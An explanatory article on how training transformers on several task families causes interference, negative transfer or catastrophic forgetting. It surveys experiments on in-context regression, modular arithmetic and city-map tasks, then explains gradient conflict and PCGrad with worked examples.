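# Interference and forgetting between task families in transformers trained on mixed and sequential tasks

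## What are task families, and how can they interfere?

Interference between task families occurs when training a neural network on one kind of task worsens its performance on another. It arises because a network stores everything it learns in one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training on any task changes them. In the classic demonstration, from 1989, the cognitive scientists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. A single round of the new sums ruined its answers to the old ones. In another experiment, the network easily learned two lists of paired items when training mixed them, but forgot the first list when it was trained on the second afterward. According to French's review *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*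 (1999), researchers generally credit McCloskey and Cohen's paper and one by Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

Much current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model may translate, do arithmetic and write code with the same weights.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer converts each element of its input (a fragment of a word, say, or a number) into a long list of numbers. This list is the residual stream at that position, and it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

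h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention update has gone in. The final output therefore depends on a running sum to which every component has contributed.

The attention update comes from several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between positions. A head computes a query at one position and keys at the positions it can draw on, scores how well the query matches each key, and copies a blend of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. The other update comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position separately. It projects the stream onto a usually much larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back.

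This design doesn't assign heads or neurons to particular tasks, but it leaves room for them to divide the work. Each head works with only a small part of the stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that two heads can write to entirely different directions in it and so never interact. But the stream has too few dimensions to give every neuron a separate direction. By their count, the first half of a 50-layer model contains about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

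Training sets the weights by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and measures the error with a loss function. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is calculated only from the examples in the batch, so if these all come from one kind of task, the update doesn't reflect how the same weights affect performance on other tasks.

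### Linear and quadratic functions as a test case

Tasks in natural language are hard to separate into clean kinds, and it is hard to say what the best possible answer would be. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced a setting without these difficulties. They trained a transformer on prompts of the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query,

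and the model had to predict f(x_query). The training program drew a new function f for every prompt. In the basic version f was linear, f(x) = w·x, with inputs in 20 dimensions and random numbers for the weight vector w. The prompt never contained w itself, so the model had to infer the function from the pairs. This is in-context learning: the model adapts to the examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed.

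The small model, with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters, was trained to minimize the squared error of its prediction after each successive pair. Over 500,000 steps, training covered 32 million different weight vectors. Memorizing them cannot explain the model's accuracy, because choosing the best one for each new prompt would still give an error of about 0.2, whereas the model reached 0.0006 when given 40 pairs. It had learned a general procedure for fitting linear functions that was nearly as accurate as least squares, the optimal method for this problem.

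All linear functions together form a task family, also called a function class. One particular linear function, with its own w, is a task instance. To study more than one family, researchers add another kind of function. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, used two-dimensional inputs and this pair:

- linear: f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
- quadratic: f(x) = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3

The factor √3 keeps the outputs of the two families on a similar scale. For w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 3), the linear function gives −1 and the quadratic one about −4.04, so a model needs both the right weights and the right family. With two unknown weights, two pairs are normally enough to determine w once the family is known, but not to identify the family, since a linear and a quadratic function will normally both fit them exactly. Ruling one out takes a third pair. Until then, the best possible predictor,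 the Bayes mixture predictor, averages the families' predictions, weighted by each family's probability.

The distinction between family and instance matters because many experiments vary only the instances. Garg and colleagues, for example, also trained a model on just 10,000 distinct weight vectors and found a similar error. This result is informative about memorisation, but every vector defined a linear function and the same fitting procedure works for all of them, so the experiment cannot show how learning quadratic functions affects performance on linear ones. Testing that requires training data with a further level of sampling. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) made this explicit by drawing a family with some fixed probability, then a function from that family, then the inputs.

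The boundary between task families is partly a convention. Panwar and colleagues counted two sets of linear functions as two families because the first weight was 3 in one set and −3 in the other. Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024), in *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?*, trained on linear, quadratic and cubic families, but their quadratic formula contains a linear term as well as a squared one. A model that can fit linear functions has therefore already learned part of their quadratic task. It has much less of a head start in the pair used by Rød and colleagues, so the amount of interference may differ between the two experiments even though both papers call their families linear and quadratic.

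### Interleaved and blocked training

Interleaved training mixes the task families throughout, while blocked training, also called sequential training, covers one family at a time. Bhasin and colleagues compared the two on linear, quadratic and cubic functions. Their blocked schedule spent a third of the steps on each family, in that order, while their interleaved schedule picked a family at random at every step. They also tried a hybrid that began with linear functions alone and then added the other families without dropping the earlier ones. Confusingly, they call the hybrid "mixed" and the fully interleaved schedule "random".

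Interleaving can also be coarse or fine. Rød and colleagues picked one family for each batch, so even under their random schedule, each update used only linear or only quadratic functions. Panwar and colleagues picked a family for each prompt, so a typical batch contains both families and its update already balances them.

Both terms describe the order of training steps, not the order of examples inside a prompt. Rød and colleagues use "interference" for an effect inside the prompt. They gave a trained model some linear pairs followed by quadratic ones, and found that more linear pairs made its quadratic predictions worse. No weights changed, so the model lost nothing it had learned in training. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, showed that grouping similar examples can help within a prompt but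 hurt during training. Their network sorted items into two categories. When a simple rule defined the categories, the network learned better from a prompt that grouped the items by category than from a shuffled one, though this advantage came from earlier training on grouped prompts. When no simple rule was available and the network had to learn by changing its weights, grouping hurt because accuracy on the first category fell rapidly while the network trained on the second.

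### Three measurements of harm

Researchers measure harm between families in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

A model trained on linear and quadratic functions together shows negative transfer if it ends up worse at quadratic functions than a model trained on quadratic functions alone. The comparison has to account for how much each model trained on quadratic functions. If half of the joint model's prompts were linear, it trained on half as many quadratic prompts as a single-family model trained for the same number of steps, and it may lag for that reason alone. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper on the speech model Whisper, adjusted for this difference when comparing joint and English-only models, because only 65% of the computation in joint training went to English speech recognition.

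Gradient conflict concerns a single update. Two task families, such as linear and quadratic functions, conflict if the gradients of their losses on the same weights have a negative inner product, so a small enough gradient step to reduce one loss will increase the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent definition, that the cosine of the angle between the gradients is negative. Measuring conflict requires no second model or record of earlier performance, but the result applies only to the current weights, and the same two families may no longer conflict a few hundred steps later. Yu and colleagues hold that conflict is not harmful on its own, because a step along the average of the two gradients still reduces the combined loss.

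Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a model's performance on an earlier task family, caused by later training on another. A common measure, set out in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), takes the model's best performance on each earlier task, subtracts its performance at the end of training, and averages the differences. This measures only behaviour. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a different prompt or brief retraining on a few old examples can sometimes restore a lost ability. Researchers call the drop spurious forgetting when the model still had the knowledge.

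A model trained on linear functions and then on quadratic ones may completely lose the ability to fit linear functions, yet show no negative transfer on quadratic functions, fitting them as well as a model trained only on quadratics. When training interleaves the two families, error on both may fall steadily, with no forgetting, but still level off above the error of two models each trained on a single family.

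### Three possible outcomes

These measurements cover only performance, so they don't establish how the trained model handles both families. In the linear and quadratic example, a quadratic function of the kind Rød and colleagues used is a linear function of the squared inputs, so a transformer could fit both families with one mechanism that receives x in one case and the squares of x in the other. It could also develop a separate mechanism for each family, or a single procedure that is somewhat wrong for at least one of them.

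Task families are separate when they use different heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream. Researchers can test for this by disabling components and measuring how performance on each family changes. If linear and quadratic functions are separate, one set of components should be necessary for linear functions but not quadratic ones, and another set should be necessary for quadratic functions but not linear ones. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Finding only one of the two sets is weak evidence of separation, since quadratic functions might suffer more from any damage because they are harder.

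The result of the test depends on which components are disabled. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks, an older architecture, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They focused on two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, disabling the neurons most specialised for either task produced no double dissociation, with a score of 0.00 on their index. Removing directions in the network's activity, each spread over many neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions no longer had to be at right angles. The tasks were partly separate in this network even though disabling neurons did not reveal it, so a failure to find specialised heads or neurons in a transformer is poor evidence against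 separation.

Task families share computation when they depend on the same components and none performs worse for it. Disabling those components harms all the families. Bhasin and colleagues saw this in their transformer when they masked seven heads that link each output f(x) to its input x. Errors rose across the families, far more than when they masked seven other heads. This sharing is unsurprising, because every family needs to match inputs with outputs. The result doesn't show whether the families also share components in later steps, where they need different calculations. A model could well share some components and separate others.

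Disabling components produces the same result for a compromise solution, because the families again depend on the same components. However, in a compromise at least one family performs worse than it could alone, so identifying one also requires a comparison with single-family models, matched for size and for training on that family. The prompts must also be long enough to make the family clear. After two pairs from the example above, even an ideal predictor would hedge between a linear and a quadratic answer, and its error would look like the result of a compromise. If the error persists after ten or twenty pairs, when the family is no longer in doubt, ambiguity in the prompt cannot explain it.

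## When does training on several families at once help, and when does it hurt?

A model trained jointly on several task families can perform as well on each as a specialist trained on that family alone. Panwar and colleagues found this with two families of linear functions in 20 dimensions. In dense regression, all 20 weights were random numbers. In sparse regression, three were random and the rest were zero. The joint model drew half its prompts from each family. On dense prompts, it was about as accurate as the dense specialist and least squares. On sparse prompts, it roughly matched the sparse specialist and Lasso, a fitting method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Training lasted 500,000 steps by default, so the joint model saw about half as many prompts from each family as that family's specialist did.

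The result also held for linear functions mixed with decision trees, and for decision trees mixed with small neural networks. A model trained on three linear families did slightly worse than the specialists on short prompts, but the gap closed before the prompts reached 20 pairs, so the ambiguity of short prompts can explain it.

In an earlier version of the dense and sparse experiment, the model used least squares for both families, which hurt its scores on sparse regression because least squares doesn't use the fact that most of the sparse weights are zero. Panwar and colleagues traced the problem to the scale of the outputs. The variance was 20 for dense functions and 3 for sparse ones, so dense errors dominated the loss. A family that is rare in training can be underweighted in a similar way. Rescaling the outputs to equal variance solved the problem, as did raising the share of sparse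 prompts to 87%. One model was trained with that larger share but without the usual progression from easier to harder prompts. It was still using least squares after 500,000 steps but had learned both families by 800,000, so the network had enough capacity for both solutions.

These experiments cannot show whether the families share computation, because Panwar and colleagues measured only the transformer's behaviour. Even the weight vector they worked out was inferred from its predictions.

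### Learning sooner in company

Transformers trained on in-context tasks often go through a plateau, a long stretch in which the loss barely moves, before they suddenly improve. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) measured this plateau for six task families, alone and in combination. Four were kinds of regression, including LeakyReLU, a family of linear functions with their negative outputs halved. The other two were sparse parities, in which the input is a list of ten values, each +1 or −1, and the output is the product of two or three of them. The model has to infer which ones.

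The table gives the average number of training steps before the model left the plateau.

| Family | Alone | With one other | With five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35,600 | 13,800 | 1,900 |
| Sparse linear | 33,800 | 17,500 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic | 17,100 | 9,900 | 2,400 |
| LeakyReLU | 9,700 | 3,700 | 1,900 |
| Parity of two inputs | over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three inputs | over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 3,200 |

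Step counts understate the gain, because every batch held 64 prompts divided equally among the families. With six families, only a sixth of the prompts were linear, and the number of linear prompts the model needed to leave the plateau fell from about 2.3 million to about 20,000. All six families trained together left the plateau within 3,200 steps, while the fastest family needed 9,700 when trained alone, so the fastest family's speed alone cannot explain the gain.

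During the plateau, the model already recognises the family but makes the same predictions for every function in that family. If the weights of the linear functions average 0.5, for instance, it predicts close to 0.5 times the sum of the inputs, whichever linear function produced the example pairs in the prompt. It still has to learn to use those pairs to identify the particular function. Kim and colleagues suggest that part of this skill is common to all the families and that this common part takes so long to learn. Training on several families at once would then help because each family combines the common part with something different.

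Kim and colleagues tested the idea by saving a model just as it left the plateau on one family, then training it on another. The second plateau was shorter than for a model starting from random weights. They also pretrained models to look up an item that had appeared earlier in the prompt and copy the value paired with it. Induction heads, a well-known type of attention circuit, do this, so they were an obvious candidate for the common part. But this pretraining did not significantly shorten the later plateaus, so the common part must be something else, which Kim and colleagues could not identify.

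A toy network without in-context learning showed the same speed-up. It had to learn several outputs of the form u_m·σ(Ax), where the matrix A defines features that all outputs share, σ is a nonlinear function, and u_m sets how output m weights the features. The plateau was much shorter when the vectors u_m came from different distributions than when they all came from one. This supports the "several views" explanation, at least for a network whose outputs are designed to share features.

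Training on two families together can also help only one of them. Kim and colleagues combined quadratic regression with Regbench, a task in which the model infers the rules of a randomly generated formal language. Adding Regbench shortened the plateau for quadratic regression, but adding quadratic regression did not help with Regbench.

The saved-model experiment is better evidence of shared mechanisms than good scores are, because weights trained on one family made another easier to learn. It doesn't show that a finished model uses the same heads or neurons for both families, since the model could start with a common mechanism and later develop separate ones.

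### Learning with a smaller model

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) studied how joint training affects the size of the smallest model that can learn a task. The tasks were nested arithmetic such as ADD(2, PROD(3, 4)), where ADD is addition, PROD multiplication, and every result is the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. The researchers trained one-head transformers of many sizes, fitted a curve to accuracy against number of parameters, and defined the minimum size as the point where the curve reached 80% of its maximum.

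Addition was one of the hardest operations to learn alone. Training it together with multiplication reduced the minimum size by a factor of 3.6 ± 1.6 across the non-prime moduli tested. With prime moduli the factor was 0.85 ± 0.25, so there was no benefit. Pairing addition with NADD, which alternately adds and subtracts, also gave no benefit.

The difference between prime and non-prime moduli gives a clue to the mechanism. With a modulus of 20, whether a sum or product is odd or even depends only on whether the inputs are odd or even. The same principle applies to every divisor of the modulus. For example, the remainder of a sum or product after division by 5 depends only on the remainders of the two inputs. A prime modulus has no divisors other than 1 and itself, so the model can't use this shortcut. Both and colleagues looked at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers as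 they enter the network. When the training data included multiplication and the modulus was 42 or 45, numbers with the same remainder clustered together. They did not cluster with a modulus of 43, and models trained on addition alone showed only weak clustering.

To check that this structure mattered, Both and colleagues replaced the addition table with random answers, keeping only the rule that A + B equals B + A. Training on maximum and median operations makes ordinary addition much easier to learn, but it made the random table harder. The joint model never mastered the random table (they report an accuracy of about 20% in one place and 60% in another). The extra tasks encouraged a representation of numbers that was useless for a table without numerical structure, so extra tasks do not help simply by adding variety. Surprisingly, ordinary addition alone needed a slightly larger model than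 the random table did, which suggests that small models trained only on addition were largely memorising.

In another experiment, a small model trained on addition and multiplication, and the multiplication was gradually removed until only addition was left. Its accuracy on addition exceeded 95%, against about 15% for a model of the same size trained only on addition. The small network could represent a good method for addition, but training on addition alone failed to find it. The minimum size is therefore a limit on what this training procedure can discover, and joint training did not add capacity.

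The clearest case of a shared sub-computation comes from reorderings (permutations). The full task was to combine two reorderings of six items, each made up of a reordering of the top three and one of the bottom three. Two easier tasks covered only the top or only the bottom half, so each was part of the full task. Adding them reduced the model size needed, though it is less clear by how much. Both and colleagues report a factor of five to six, but the sizes they list for 90% accuracy, 1,900 and 1,100 parameters, differ by a factor of less than two.

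The clustered embeddings are only partial evidence of shared computation. Every operation uses the same embedding table by design, so the informative finding is that multiplication gives the table a structure that addition can use. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), a study of input length, offers some evidence about later layers. It describes transformers that could handle a task at lengths beyond those in that task's training data, but only if they had also trained on a related task. This transfer correlated with the reuse of the same attention heads across the two tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence than showing that disabling those heads harms both tasks, but it does concern components that carry out the computation.

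### Does similarity predict a good partner?

Multiplication was the helpful training partner for addition, even though addition looks far more like NADD. Both and colleagues conclude that two tasks must share basic computations for joint training to help, and that addition and NADD do not share the right ones.

That explanation is incomplete. A difference is odd or even under exactly the same conditions as a sum, and the remainder trick works for subtraction with any divisor of the modulus. Addition and NADD thus share at least as much usable structure as addition and multiplication do, but neither task leads training to it. Sums are spread evenly over all possible answers, which gives a model no easy place to start. Products are spread unevenly, and with a modulus of 20, three quarters of them are even. Both and colleagues suggest that this unevenness makes multiplication easier to learn,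 because a model can pick up the frequent answers first and refine them later. A good partner for addition would then have to use something that addition also needs and that training can find without addition's help.

This account does not explain every result. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, LeakyReLU regression was the fastest of the six families to learn alone, yet models learned it even sooner when they also trained on slower families. Combinations of three families can also behave differently from pairs. Training on finding a maximum alongside multiplication reduced the minimum model size needed for multiplication by a factor of 3.3 ± 1.3, even when the modulus was prime. When addition was included as well, multiplication needed a model about 30% larger than it did alone.

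Similar tasks can help each other, and in one study the presence of one relevant task mattered more than the number of tasks. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained transformers on different numbers of integer tasks and then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new one, subtracting one from a number. Models trained on four tasks got 0.3% of the answers right. Those trained on eight got 72%, but the eight included adding one, and without it accuracy fell to 17%. With 16 tasks, including adding one, accuracy was only 21%. Each task got less training in the larger mix, which explains part of the drop, but doubling the training raised accuracy only to 36%. The results varied a lot between runs, and removing a task also changed how much training the others received.

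Even tasks that are identical in form can interfere with each other. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences in which each term is a times the previous term plus b times the one before it, modulo 127. Each choice of a and b is a separate rule, so by a strict definition the rules all belong to one family. A two-layer transformer learned ten rules when a tag before each term stated the rule, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence. Larger models learned three without tags, and no model tested learned four by joint training.

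The contrast suggests that the model's main difficulty was working out which rule was in force, rather than applying several rules, although the two set-ups also differed in their training data. Each additional rule adds an alternative to exclude. Kim and colleagues' models did not have this problem, since they could recognise the family even during the plateau. Chen and colleagues did get the two-layer model to learn four rules by introducing them one at a time, much as in the hybrid schedule of Bhasin and colleagues. As with addition, the model had enough capacity for a solution that joint training from scratch did not find.

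### Seven tasks on one map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used tasks that had a common element by design, whereas it takes some analysis to see what two arithmetic tasks have in common. All the tasks concerned a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The model never saw the coordinates. Each city had a random identification number, and each training example was a question with its answer, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769.

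There were seven tasks:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of the triangle between three cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside the area enclosed by several others
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Each task had a million training examples. Each transformer had six layers and processed 42 million examples in total, including repeats, regardless of how many tasks it trained on.

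The model could learn six of the tasks alone, but its accuracy on the crossing task stayed near chance. It did learn the crossing task when that task was paired with any of the other six, even though it then saw only half as many crossing examples. Park speculates that the partner task leads the model to work out where the cities are, which the crossing task can then use. Consistent with this idea, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to read the cities' coordinates from the model's activations) could not recover the coordinates at any point when the model trained on crossing alone. With the other six tasks, the probe eventually recovered them almost perfectly.

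Although those six models all contained the coordinates, they arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, training on angles a smooth sheet, and training on compass directions separate clusters. To compare two models, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, this method computes the inner products between the vectors of all pairs of cities, centres them, and puts them in a matrix. With K and L as the matrices for the two models,

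CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale.

The average CKA between models trained on one task each was as low as 0.48 for some pairs of tasks. Between models trained on two tasks each, it was above 0.84 for every combination Park compared, including models with no task in common. Adding a third task made little further difference in the later layers. Park suggests that many arrangements of the cities are good enough for one task but fewer suit several, so models trained on more tasks end up with similar solutions. Accuracy alone cannot explain the convergence, because the single-task models also performed well.

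Meng and colleagues saw a weaker version of this with permutations. Pairs of models trained on one property each had an average CKA of 0.09 when the properties were not directly related and 0.14 when they were. Pairs trained on four properties each averaged 0.29, even when no property in one set was directly related to any in the other. Training on more tasks seems to make representations more similar, but the convergence in Park's experiment may be so strong because all of its tasks depend on the same two coordinates.

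Agreement between two models doesn't show that tasks share representations within one model. Park's most relevant evidence for such sharing comes from a check on method. In a model trained on several tasks, the vector for a city was almost the same whichever task the question named. This suggests that all the tasks use one map. It doesn't show how they use it, because Park did not disable any components, and the model could calculate angles and areas with entirely different neurons.

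### New cities and a divergent task

If all seven tasks rely on one map, adding a city to the map through one task should make it available to the others. Park tested this with 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Park took a model that had already learned all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples of one task that included Atlantis cities, 20,000 of the original examples to prevent forgetting, and a few hundred examples without Atlantis cities from each task. The new examples contradicted nothing in the old data.

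After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities to a significant degree in every task, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

Park then fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks. Many pairs did at least as well as the better of their two tasks alone, as one would expect. If angles alone teach the model to use Atlantis in the area task, for example, then angles and distances together should teach it at least as well. But pairs that included distance tended to do worse than the better task alone, so adding distance examples undid some of the benefit of the other task. This is negative transfer, and it occurred even though the examples were shuffled together and the amount of data from the other task was unchanged.

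Park fitted the probe to the original cities and used it to locate the new Atlantis cities. The errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was one of the fine-tuning tasks as when it was not. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the beginning placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem. A model with about four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, so a shortage of capacity was probably not the cause either.

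Park calls distance a "divergent" task because models trained only on distance represented the cities least like the other single-task models. Pairs of single-task models with low CKA tended to show poor transfer between their tasks in fine-tuning, though the relationship was loose. Park describes the finding as correlational. It is also hard to generalise from, because distance was the only divergent task of the seven and may be harmful for some other reason.

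Surface similarity between tasks would not have identified distance as the harmful one. A perimeter is a sum of distances, so distance and perimeter share a calculation at least as obviously as any other two of the seven tasks, yet they were Park's main example of a pair that failed to put Atlantis on the model's map. Distance was harmless during the original training, where it was one of the partners that made the crossing task learnable. The same task can therefore help while a model is building its map and hurt when a new city is added later. Park hypothesizes that gradient descent on distance examples stores new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use, even though the model reads the old cities from a common map.

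## Does gradient conflict predict harm?

Researchers often attribute negative transfer to gradient conflict. Park's hypothesis about the distance task does not involve conflict, because updates in directions the other tasks do not use would neither help nor hurt them. Conflict has a precise meaning for a single training step, but its effect on the finished model is much less certain.

### The effect of one step

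Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses of families A and B at the current weights θ. A step of gradient descent on A alone, with step size η, moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. Over a small enough step, B's loss is close to linear, so

L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η g_A·g_B.

The inner product g_A·g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on A lowers B's loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if negative, in which case the gradients conflict.

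In a model with two weights, if g_A = (1, 0), g_B = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1, the inner product of the gradients is −1. A step on A alone lowers A's loss by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1, while a step on B alone lowers B's loss by 0.5 and raises A's by 0.1. Batches that contain only one family, like those of Rød and colleagues, produce steps of this kind. If a batch contains both families and the training program adds their gradients, the sum is (0, 2), so B's loss falls by 0.4 and A's stays the same.

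Cosine similarity measures only the directions of the gradients:

cos φ = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

The cosine here is about −0.45. If g_B were ten times as long, the cosine would be the same, but the summed gradient would be (−9, 20) and the step would raise A's loss by 0.9. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found such imbalances in language models trained on a mixture of tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. Some tasks produced much larger gradients than others but did not necessarily improve more.

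The effect of a step on A also depends on the curvature of B's loss. The next term in the approximation is ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, so that the first-order effect is zero, but B's loss has a curvature of 10 in the direction of g_A. With g_A = (1, 0) and η = 0.1, the step on A still raises B's loss by 0.05. This matters for forgetting because a model that has fully learned B is near a minimum of B's loss, where g_B is almost zero. Training on A can then do damage that the first measurement of conflict would miss.

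The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Transformers usually train with the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so the step can point in a different direction from the gradient. For example, if g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (1, −2), their inner product is +1. If Adam moved both weights by the same amount, replacing (3, 1) with (1, 1), the inner product with g_B would be −1 and the step would hurt B.

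### Tests of the formula

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the first-order prediction on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 language models. They sorted benchmark questions into those a model answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. For each mastered question, they calculated the inner product between the question's gradient and the gradient of the new training material. Among the questions with negative inner products, they compared the top third by magnitude with the bottom third.

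The largest Qwen model (7 billion parameters) forgot 36.0% of the strongly conflicting questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.9% of the weakly conflicting ones. Models forgot a larger share of the strongly conflicting questions in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although in one the gap was only 12.6% to 11.1%.

The inner product depends on gradient size as well as direction, which complicates this result. A question that the model only just gets right tends to have a large gradient, and almost any further training might make the model get it wrong. Yang and colleagues provided better evidence of cause by freezing each weight whose own contribution to the inner product was negative and training the others. The same Qwen model then forgot none of the mastered MMLU questions, compared with 17.5% in ordinary training, and it learned 41.6% of the new ones instead of 28.0%.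 They needed the mastered questions to choose which weights to freeze.

A much simpler system shows the same pattern. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes simulated electrical networks that learned two tasks in sequence, with a parameter controlling how similar the tasks were. When the tasks were identical, their gradients lined up and there was no forgetting. When the tasks required opposite outputs for the same inputs, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. At intermediate similarity, the cosines between the gradients were noisier, partly because a gradient can be very small near a compromise between the tasks.

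### Why cosines are often close to zero

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and typically deviates from it by about 1/√n, which is about 0.0003 for the 9.5 million weights in Garg and colleagues' transformer. Real gradients are not random and often share directions, but gradients from unrelated tasks can easily have a cosine close to zero. About half of these tiny values would be negative by chance. Noise from small batches also pulls measured cosines towards zero, because it lengthens both gradients without aligning them.

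Counting conflicts can be misleading because a count ignores how strong they are. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on pairs of tasks by adding small trainable matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. When commonsense questions were paired with mathematical ones, larger added matrices tended to produce conflict at more of the recorded steps. But the cosines between the two tasks' gradients also moved closer to zero, so the conflicts were typically weaker.

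The same researchers trained tiny networks on pairs of yes-or-no tasks. Conflict was strongest with three hidden neurons, where the cosine averaged −0.81 over training. With seven or more neurons, the average cosine was still negative, yet every network reached almost zero loss on both tasks.

Gradients from broad kinds of text conflict little in large language models. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured gradients while training a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six types of English text. The cosines between languages seldom fell below −0.1, and English and German were particularly well aligned. The cosines between types of English text were mostly positive. In both models, the cosines started high and declined during training. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that gradients in multi-task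 vision models similarly drift towards right angles, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) links larger language models to less gradient interference with a rare task.

These results may not carry over to linear and quadratic functions. Two kinds of English text share vocabulary and grammar, so most of what a model learns from one is useful for the other. Li and colleagues note that conflict is common in vision and in small language models.

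Tasks can also interfere when their gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found almost orthogonal gradients for reasoning and external tool use, yet a separate measure of interference between the two abilities was mostly negative, indicating interference, for every combination of model and dataset. The gradients were measured at the models' starting weights, so conflict may have developed later. Curvature could also explain the result.

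In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at the total change in the weights after training instead of the gradient at one step. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, either by imitating written answers or by reinforcement learning. Imitating mathematics answers cut the model's accuracy on logic from 31% to 15%, while after reinforcement learning on mathematics it was 33%. The cosines between the weight changes for different tasks were around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning. With imitation, they ranged in size from about 0.1 to 1, and some were negative.

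Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does little damage because its updates are small, sparse and almost orthogonal. How much orthogonality contributes is hard to tell, since the weight changes from imitation were about 250 times as long as those from reinforcement learning. They also count any large overlap as interference, even a positive one, whereas the first-order formula treats a positive inner product as a benefit. Whether training on mathematics hurts logic depends on how the mathematics update lines up with the gradient of the logic loss, which is not quite what the cosine between two weight changes measures.

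Some researchers use an even looser definition. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) says that differently worded prompts interfere in a small Llama model because their gradients often had opposite signs on individual weights. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.543, so a small training step on one wording would usually reduce the loss on another. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have opposite signs on the second weight, but their inner product is positive (9 − 1 = 8).

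### Gradient surgery

If conflict causes harm, removing it should improve joint training. Yu and colleagues proposed a method for this called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B,

and likewise for g_B. It then adds the results. In the two-weight example, g_A becomes (0.8, 0.4) and g_B becomes (0, 2), so the step direction is (0.8, 2.4). With η = 0.1, A's loss falls by 0.08 and B's by 0.4. The plain sum lowered B's loss by the same amount but gave A nothing.

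Part of this gain comes from PCGrad's longer step. If its step were the same length as the plain one, it would lower A's loss by about 0.06 and B's by 0.32. The total of 0.38 is slightly less than the 0.40 from the plain sum, which points in the direction that lowers the combined loss fastest. At equal step length, PCGrad therefore shifts some of the progress from B to A.

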